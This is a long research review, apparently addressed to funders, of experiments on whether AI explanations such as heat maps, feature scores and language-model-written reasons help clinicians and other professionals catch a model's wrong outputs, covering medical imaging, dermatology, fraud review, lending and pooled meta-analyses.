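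A separate problem is that He and colleagues added constraints that pushed the explanation scores towards medical knowledge after a panel of doctors reviewed early versions. In one case, the original explanation showed that a combination of blood glucose and insulin records had lowered the recommended dose, when medically it should have raised it. After the change, the explanation showed that it had raised the dose.

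Experts' agreement with the ten highest-ranked inputs rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But if the model did weigh those records in the wrong direction, the first explanation was faithful, and the constraint hid an error that a clinician could have caught. Funders should ask any team that uses expert feedback this way to retest the explanations against the model afterwards.

In other designs, the explanation cannot help physicians tell safe advice from dangerous advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which physicians saw either safe or deliberately dangerous recommendations, with identical explanations for both versions of the same patient's case. Such an experiment can measure how often physicians follow dangerous advice, but not whether a better explanation would have warned them.

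### Large differences between clinicians

Average results can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages. The model's explanations used heat maps to show which parts of each image matched training images.

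The participants' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant. The same ten people took part in all three stages, but the researchers compared the stages as if each had different participants, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

No estimate of fetal age is exactly right, so the usual definition of a catch rate does not apply. Nicolson and colleagues counted overreliance when a participant relied on the model although her own first estimate was better, and underreliance when she did not rely on the model although its estimate was better. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that was again not significant. With explanations, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance. The model's average error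 was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better if they had relied on it more.

One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had usually improved. Replacing two or three people in a ten-person trial can therefore change the average result.

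Information shown alongside an explanation can also affect reliance. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran an online experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores substantially increased trust but led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. Some explanation features increased participants' stress. A related paper, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), describes four systems with increasing amounts of explanation and warns of possible harm.

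Rezaeian's group treated confidence scores as one level of explainability, as UKRI's call does with uncertainty estimates. But the effect in this experiment came from showing a confidence percentage, so it is not evidence against heat maps or feature scores.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, most of them physicians and 15% medical students. They showed participants one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each of eight kinds of explanation. Across all eight, participants trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The combination that participants rated highest, a box on the image and a written report, still led to false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones 20% of the time.

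The figure of one half should worry anyone who expects physicians to notice errors, particularly as half of the diagnoses in the survey were wrong. The ranking of methods is less reliable. The survey paired each method with only one wrong diagnosis, so heat maps may have done badly because their case was difficult.

### Model correctness, expertise and type of explanation

The following table sorts the experiments with yes-or-no judgments of the AI's advice by how often the AI was wrong.

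| Experiment | AI wrong | Effect of the explanation | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Never | Arrows: accuracy up 5.66% for non-radiologists | Impossible to measure |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye-tracking | 13–23% on test images | Named, outlined signs: accuracy up 2.8 points | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues, first experiment | 19% on test images | Named, outlined signs: no significant change in accuracy | 37% without, 32% with |
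| Boxes against example images (2024) | 25% | Boxes better by 7.5 points when advice was right | About 24% with boxes, 26% with examples |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Half of outputs from biased models | Heat maps: no significant repair | Not reported |
| Wagner and Schlippe | 50% | Eight kinds compared | About 50% overall |

The effect of explanations depends most clearly on whether the AI was right. Clear marks on an image made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, but none of the experiments in the table found a significant improvement when the advice was wrong. In their review, Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations were more likely to reduce clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. Senoner's result is the main exception.

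However, the evidence about wrong advice is limited. The experiment with boxes and example images collected 429 judgments of wrong advice. Even if they had all come from different people, it could reliably have detected only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Experiments of this size could miss a smaller but still valuable improvement.

Results were less consistent for expertise. Explanations seemed to help non-radiologists more than radiologists, and junior diabetes clinicians more than senior ones. But in the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of skin imaging gained slightly more, and the later one found no relationship. The X-ray result is also weaker than it looks, because the gains of 5.66% and 3.41% are close, and finding only one of them significant does not show that the two groups responded differently. Radiologists also had less room to improve.

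The most direct comparison of explanation types comes from an experiment on remote diagnosis of strep throat. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes 121 participants who received AI advice with feature scores, example cases or figures on the model's performance. They detected between 60% and 62% of infections in all three groups, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. The AI advice greatly improved detection, but neither feature scores nor example cases helped more than the performance figures.

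Experiments that introduce a model and its explanation together cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how lung cancer patients would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% once they had both the model and its feature scores, but the model alone might have produced the same gain.

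This problem probably explains part of the disagreement between reviews. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports better decisions in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four. Many of the 34 compared clinicians before and after they received assistance, and one of the positive results is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI assistance that included heat maps. Of the 13 studies of performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. A funder deciding whether to pay for explanations should give more weight to the Jackson review, because the alternative to a model with explanations is usually the same model without them.

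The ward doctor's written requirement is a catch rate of 75%, up from 60%. In the experiments that allow a catch rate to be calculated, clinicians who saw explanations caught between about a quarter and a half of wrong outputs. Those figures come from different tasks and errors of different difficulty, so they do not show that 75% is unachievable for pneumonia. But a team that promises 75% should first run a pilot that includes wrong outputs and measure how many errors its doctors catch without an explanation.

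## Clinical experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model could explain the 0.87 to the ward doctor in a sentence, such as "hazy shadowing in the lower right lung suggests pneumonia". When a diagnosis is wrong, a heat map sometimes looks wrong too, but a written explanation rarely does, because language models write fluently in support of both right and wrong diagnoses. The text may not necessarily describe the computation that produced the diagnosis.

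Readers may also be less inclined to check a text. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to verify them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly. Two experiments come close by comparing written reasons with other ways of explaining a diagnosis.

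### Skin disease, lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed photographs of skin to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, but the figures below are from the preprint.

Each participant judged 12 images with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's diagnosis and confidence either alone or with a heat map, three similar images, or a few written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it their own model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to justify that diagnosis from the image, without information about how their model had reached it.

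The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The model was right about ten of each person's images and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| What lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
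| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on the model's wrong diagnoses equals the catch rate. Written reasons lowered the catch rate by 6.5 points more than the diagnosis alone did. After adjustment, the researchers estimate this extra harm at 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

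Written reasons still gave the highest overall accuracy because the model was usually right. Over 1,000 images with the same error rate, they would add about 40 correct decisions where the model was right and lose about 11 where it was wrong. They would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong diagnosis were at least 3.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be the case when the model misses a melanoma.

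Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. Written explanations apparently did not have to be good to persuade lay people. When the model was right, lay people gained 11.7 points more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps, and 9.2 points more than from poorly matched images.

The text often cited ambiguous signs and rarely invented one. In one case, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text noted that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person who checked this against the photograph could easily have agreed. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and a reader needs medical knowledge to see how little the observation proves.

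### Whether the physicians really resisted errors

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each image, and the images covered dozens of skin conditions. The researchers chose the images so that the model would be right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average.

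The physicians gained most from the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the study for MIT, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of these physicians, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point loss with written reasons to a 4.4-point gain.

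When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. But the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Lay people lost 21.1 points, about 30% of their unaided accuracy. The same proportional loss among physicians would have been only about 3.5 points, or roughly three judgments in each group of 38 physicians.

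Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that physicians rejected the model's wrong diagnoses. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would score zero both times. To show whether physicians resisted bad advice, the study would need to report how often they followed it.

The researchers gave 320 medical students the physicians' task to separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty. They called a participant "deferential" if she was wrong on every image that the model got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, after adjustment (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is some evidence that experience helps, but participants could also meet the definition through lack of skill alone. Someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the model would still get two such images wrong 78%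 of the time, and three wrong 69% of the time.

The same problem affects the finding that, without AI, deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people (65.8% versus 72.5%). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents the weaker performance of medical students as evidence that resistance to errors grows with clinical experience. That may be true, but part of the pattern results from how the researchers counted.

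Written reasons had one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they saw written reasons (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). The advantage over the other displays persisted when the model was wrong. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, but the experiment did not test whether they would.

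Half of the participants saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. They then looked at each image again with the AI's output hidden, so that both halves made two decisions. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians with written reasons, the share rose by 19.0 points, the largest increase for any display. Only about 19 physicians saw written reasons in each order, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, as the ward doctor's requirement specifies, but this experiment gives only weak support for that recommendation.

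### Written reasons and heat maps for chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested written explanations on a task similar to a ward doctor's work. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, aiming for people who were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with an added heat map, 20 with an added written explanation and 20 with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time.

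Participants thought they were using four different models, but the same network produced all the advice. The software that wrote the reasons was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so its wording for certainty and doubt was much like a radiologist's.

Average accuracy across all the X-rays was similar in the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They only had to judge whether the suggested finding was present, so these are differences in the share of wrong suggestions they caught. Each of the 85 participants judged about six wrong suggestions per condition, giving around 500 such judgments per condition, far more than in most of the clinical experiments with heat maps.

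Three radiologists also rated how medically correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. An explanation could describe the X-ray accurately and still support the wrong finding. The table shows how the two kinds of correctness interacted.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Users accept good advice | Users doubt good advice |
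| **Advice wrong** | Users accept bad advice | Users notice bad advice |

When the advice was wrong but the written reasons were comparatively correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations with high ratings from the radiologists led participants to accept it.

Poor explanations of wrong advice were more useful, because their mistakes helped participants see that the AI was wrong. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants' accuracy was 7.1 points higher with both written reasons and a heat map than with written reasons alone, and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. Participants may have checked the written reasons and the heat map against each other.

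Matching the quality of the explanation to the correctness of the advice mattered less for text explanations alone, because people tended to agree with the advice even when the text was poor. This helped them when the advice was right but poorly explained. In those cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps.

For funders, this means that a project that makes explanations of X-rays more accurate without improving the diagnoses may not make the system safer, because it may remove the mistakes that would have alerted doctors to a wrong diagnosis. However, Kayser and colleagues chose their examples to include many levels of explanation quality, and wrong diagnoses usually came with worse explanations, so misleading combinations of diagnosis and explanation may be less common in practice than in the experiment.

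Participants preferred written reasons to every other condition and ranked heat maps last, below no explanation. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate. A funder who chose between the two kinds of explanation by asking users would pick written reasons, which led people to miss more errors than heat maps did. Written reasons added only about seven seconds to the 36 that participants spent on an X-ray without an explanation, so time was not much of an obstacle.

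### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for written explanations, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

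Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher than with the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong diagnoses do not support that conclusion for the comparison that matters most to a funder.

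| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasons or the standard answer. The step-by-step group did better partly because it followed more of the right diagnoses and partly because it received more of them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, so it was right about 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15.

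The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still did better. When they used only cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, they found no significant benefit. The second analysis left out many of the cases where the format could have made a difference, so it is also inconclusive.

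The standard answer also gave reasons for its diagnosis. In the researchers' example, it cites the scan findings and the patient's history in three short paragraphs. The experiment therefore compares about 190 words of explanation with about 60, and cannot show what either adds to a diagnosis without reasons.

The list of five diagnoses performed surprisingly badly, given that doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. The difference is too large to ignore, but the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasons, and some of the additional errors may have been more believable.

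### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can also write the errors themselves, which lets them choose which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

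Blinded assessors gave the physicians' diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% when the recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when they contained planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

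These averages include the three cases without errors. If performance on those cases did not change, first-choice accuracy on the other three fell by about 29 to 37 points, and the physicians would still have been right more than half the time. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some did not see its errors.

The trial shows that general training in AI does not prevent physicians from following bad advice. Both groups could read ChatGPT's recommendations, and nobody saw a diagnosis without the accompanying text, so the trial does not establish that the explanations caused physicians to follow the advice.

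In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training to receive correct explanations, misleading explanations or no explanation. Each group of 37 answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination (EndoAI, 2026). The misleading explanations were about as long as the correct ones and often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

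Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who read misleading explanations were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But students without explanations answered only 21% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would give with five options, so the students in the trial had very little knowledge to check an explanation against. No group received more than one kind of explanation, so the trial did not test whether students could tell correct explanations from misleading ones.

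In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. As with the lay people judging moles, explanations improved overall accuracy, here by about 3.3 points, but made the AI's errors harder to catch.

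### Why the results differ

The headline findings conflict mainly because the researchers compared written reasons with different things. Spitzer and colleagues' 12.2-point figure comes from a comparison with no AI. The other figures in the table below come from comparing written reasons with the same model's advice in another form or, for Khanna and colleagues, advice with and without explanations.

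| Experiment | Participants | AI wrong | Compared with | Effect when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | 17% | Diagnosis alone | Catch rate 6.5 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Physicians | About 21% | Diagnosis alone | No clear change in accuracy |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | 27% | No explanation | Accuracy 4.9 points lower |
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students | 30% | Heat map | Catch rate 6.2 points lower |

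Task difficulty probably explains much of the contrast between the physicians in the skin study and those in Pakistan. Physicians in the skin study were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could hardly fall, whereas those in Pakistan were right about 90% of the time with good recommendations and could do much worse. The skin study therefore doesn't show that qualified doctors are safe from persuasive text.

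Expertise seems to offer some protection, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The two groups started at about the same level, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the gap. But the experts still lost almost half of their accuracy. The experiment did not test written explanations, so it cannot show whether experts are also better at resisting persuasive but wrong ones.

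Based on the figures for lay people, written reasons would reduce total accuracy, compared with the diagnosis alone, only if the model were wrong more than about 42% of the time. For Khanna and colleagues' students, the threshold is 56%. But explanations made wrong advice harder to reject at error rates of both 17% and 27%, so a more accurate model would make the problem rarer but would not remove it.

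Format is the hardest factor to judge. In the skin study, the text gave reasons for a diagnosis that another model had already made, while GPT-4 gave the radiologists its own diagnoses and reasons. Radiologists who saw longer, step-by-step reasoning did not catch a larger share of wrong diagnoses than those who saw the short answer, although the longer reasoning might give an expert more places to spot a mistake. Adding a heat map to the text looks more promising, since participants with both caught more errors than those with text alone.

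Citing sources gives the reader something outside the model to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with help from a model that cited passages from its sources. On some questions, the model's answer or citations were wrong, and the invitation to participate did not mention this. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they should not have. Citations can help only if readers compare them with the answer, which a doctor with 30 seconds may not do.

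## Experiments outside medicine and pooled results

In the clinical experiments, explanations mostly made people accept more of a model's correct outputs and seldom helped them reject its wrong ones. Experiments with fraud analysts and lay people suggest the same pattern, although few directly measured what share of a model's errors people caught.

### Fraud analysts and real payments

Fraud suits this research because a company usually learns later which payments were fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose human analysts review the payments that its model classifies with the least confidence. Three professional analysts reviewed such payments in three stages, first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with the score and the six inputs that had affected it most.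 These feature attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

The analysts judged 62.0% of payments correctly with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The explanations seemed to undo much of the harm done by the score, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, even at the 10% significance level used in the study. The researchers had also picked the payments so that half were fraudulent.

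*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic version with the same three analysts. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, matching its actual rate among payments sent for review. Analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and they judged 500 payments in each condition instead of 200 or 300. The experiment also included two placebo conditions, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

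The main outcome was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. The researchers set the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at three times its value, and the cost of blocking an honest payment at 0.8 times its value, including the risk that the customer never returns. A missed fraud therefore cost 3.75 times as much as a blocked honest payment of the same size.

| What analysts saw | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
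|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| With random inputs | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy, but the explanations did not improve it further. Revenue losses were about the same with real explanations as with placebos. Analysts were also significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

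The share of frauds that analysts stopped was about ten percentage points lower when they saw real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this difference could be due to chance. But the analysts also declined significantly fewer payments overall with SHAP and LIME, which suggests they were more willing to let payments through. They were no better at telling fraudulent payments from honest ones, an ability measured by *d*′. Calculated from the table, *d*′ is 1.16 with the score alone and between 0.93 and 1.12 with the three explanation methods. Accuracy is a poor measure of this ability here, because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

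Adjusting for the lower fraud rate does not remove the disagreement between the two experiments. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the score would still have looked harmful. Either the analysts behaved differently when fraud was rarer, or the first result was partly chance, which is quite possible with 200 payments. Both experiments also introduced the explanations last, so practice could have affected the results, and three analysts are too few to represent a profession.

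The analysts' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They recognised the placebo explanations as poor and reported less confidence with them, but their decisions were about as good.

### Child welfare and the courts

Some of the most encouraging evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors comes from a tool that gave no explanations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a model gives each report a risk score and a worker decides whether to open an investigation. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

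Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This may well be because they could check it against the caller's account and earlier agency records. The study can't show whether an explanation would have led them to catch more errors or fewer. "Wrong" here meant that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

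In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found much less sign of such judgment among lay people. They asked people recruited online to predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessment still did worse than the algorithm by itself. This study also tested advice alone.

Their second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a risk assessment, including one with an explanation. In every version, participants could not judge how accurate the assessment was, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. This is evidence that an explanation is not enough to help people with little other information judge an assessment's accuracy. It is weaker evidence about judges, who have a case file and hear arguments from both sides.

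### Lending

Green and Chen's second experiment also covered loans and had the same result. But the participants were not loan officers and could not ask an applicant for a payslip.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2? Information, Humans, and Machines* reports a field experiment with human loan evaluators at a large Asian microloan company. The evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had either a large amount of information about applicants or explanations of the machine's output alone. When they had both, fewer borrowers defaulted than under the machine's decisions alone. This is one of the more favorable results for explanations, and it fits the view that users need something to check an explanation against.

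A default rate does not show what share of the model's errors the evaluators caught, or how many creditworthy applicants they turned away to achieve it. A funder would still need an experiment that reports how often loan officers catch a model's errors and how often they wrongly override it. Lenders in the United States already have to produce reasons for refusing applicants, so they could test whether showing those reasons to their staff makes any difference.

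### Two experiments that shaped the debate

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice more mistakes when they can see how a model works. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some could see how the model calculated the price from the apartment's features, while others saw only the result. The number of features also varied.

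People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This cannot be because the explanation was unfaithful, since it was the model's own calculation. The result therefore counts against the expectation that inherently interpretable models make errors visible, although a doctor who has used the same points score for years might not be overloaded by it.

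In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five inputs. When feature attributions were shown as bars pointing towards one answer or the other, every student added up the bars, often looking only at the longest. This is a sensible way to predict the model's output, but it doesn't show whether that output is right. When the scores showed only how much each input mattered, some students learned patterns in the scores and ignored the inputs, while others became confused and gave up on the explanations.

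Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, objected that earlier studies were biased in favour of explanations because they used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve their accuracy just by following its advice. Their study used an AI about as accurate as its users, on two tasks that involved judging the tone of reviews and one that used questions from a law school admission test.

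People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The clinical experiments with written reasons later found a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on medical images or on what doctors are used to.

### Illegal posts and a chatbot

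In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to explaining a single recommendation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group worked unaided, another saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Participants in the two AI groups each judged one post with correct assistance and one with assistance that contained an error.

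| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% correct | 82.0% correct |
| AI wrong | 46.0% correct | 74.0% correct |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is larger than almost any effect in the clinical experiments. The 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, the arguments would increase the total number of correct reports whenever the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time. The arguments helped most when the AI wrongly chose a plausible neighbouring law, and less when the law was plainly irrelevant. Participants took longer with the arguments (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204).

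The experiment doesn't show that the explanation caused the first group's errors, because nobody saw a suggestion without a rationale. The suggested law was also highlighted, so people may have just accepted the default. In the other AI group, the wrong law came with stronger arguments than the alternatives, but participants still had to choose for themselves. The design is worth testing with professionals, including a group that sees only the recommendation.

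Kruschel and colleagues also asked the 42 participants in their bicycle rental pilot directly where the model went wrong. Participants chose among six ranges of an input, such as wind speed. They picked the range with the large error 34% of the time after using a chatbot and 31% after using a written guide, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They had learned something about where the model was weak, but still missed about two in three of the large errors. The small difference between the groups gives no reason to prefer the chatbot.

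### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different measures, researchers first divide each difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the results, a measure of how much individuals vary. This gives the effect size. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

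*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

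They give an example of each from one set of experiments. An AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People advised by the AI reached 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

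Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations. The test doesn't fully support that advice, because it compares experiments that had explanations with others that did not, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and models.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles and provides a better test by comparing groups within the same experiments. People given AI advice with explanations were considerably more accurate than people given no help, but only very slightly more accurate than people given the advice alone.

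| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag, 2026 | AI and explanation against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag, 2026 | AI and explanation against AI alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

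With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of less than one point, and even this may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and no longer significant in those with a low risk. The effects of feature attributions, example cases and counterfactuals did not differ significantly from one another.

An average near zero does not rule out a larger benefit in a particular setting. The analysis also leaves out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as clinicians did in many of the reader studies. For a funder, the more serious limitation is that it pools accuracy, which can rise while the catch rate falls. The other meta-analyses described here also pool overall performance, so none gives an average effect of explanations on the catch rate.

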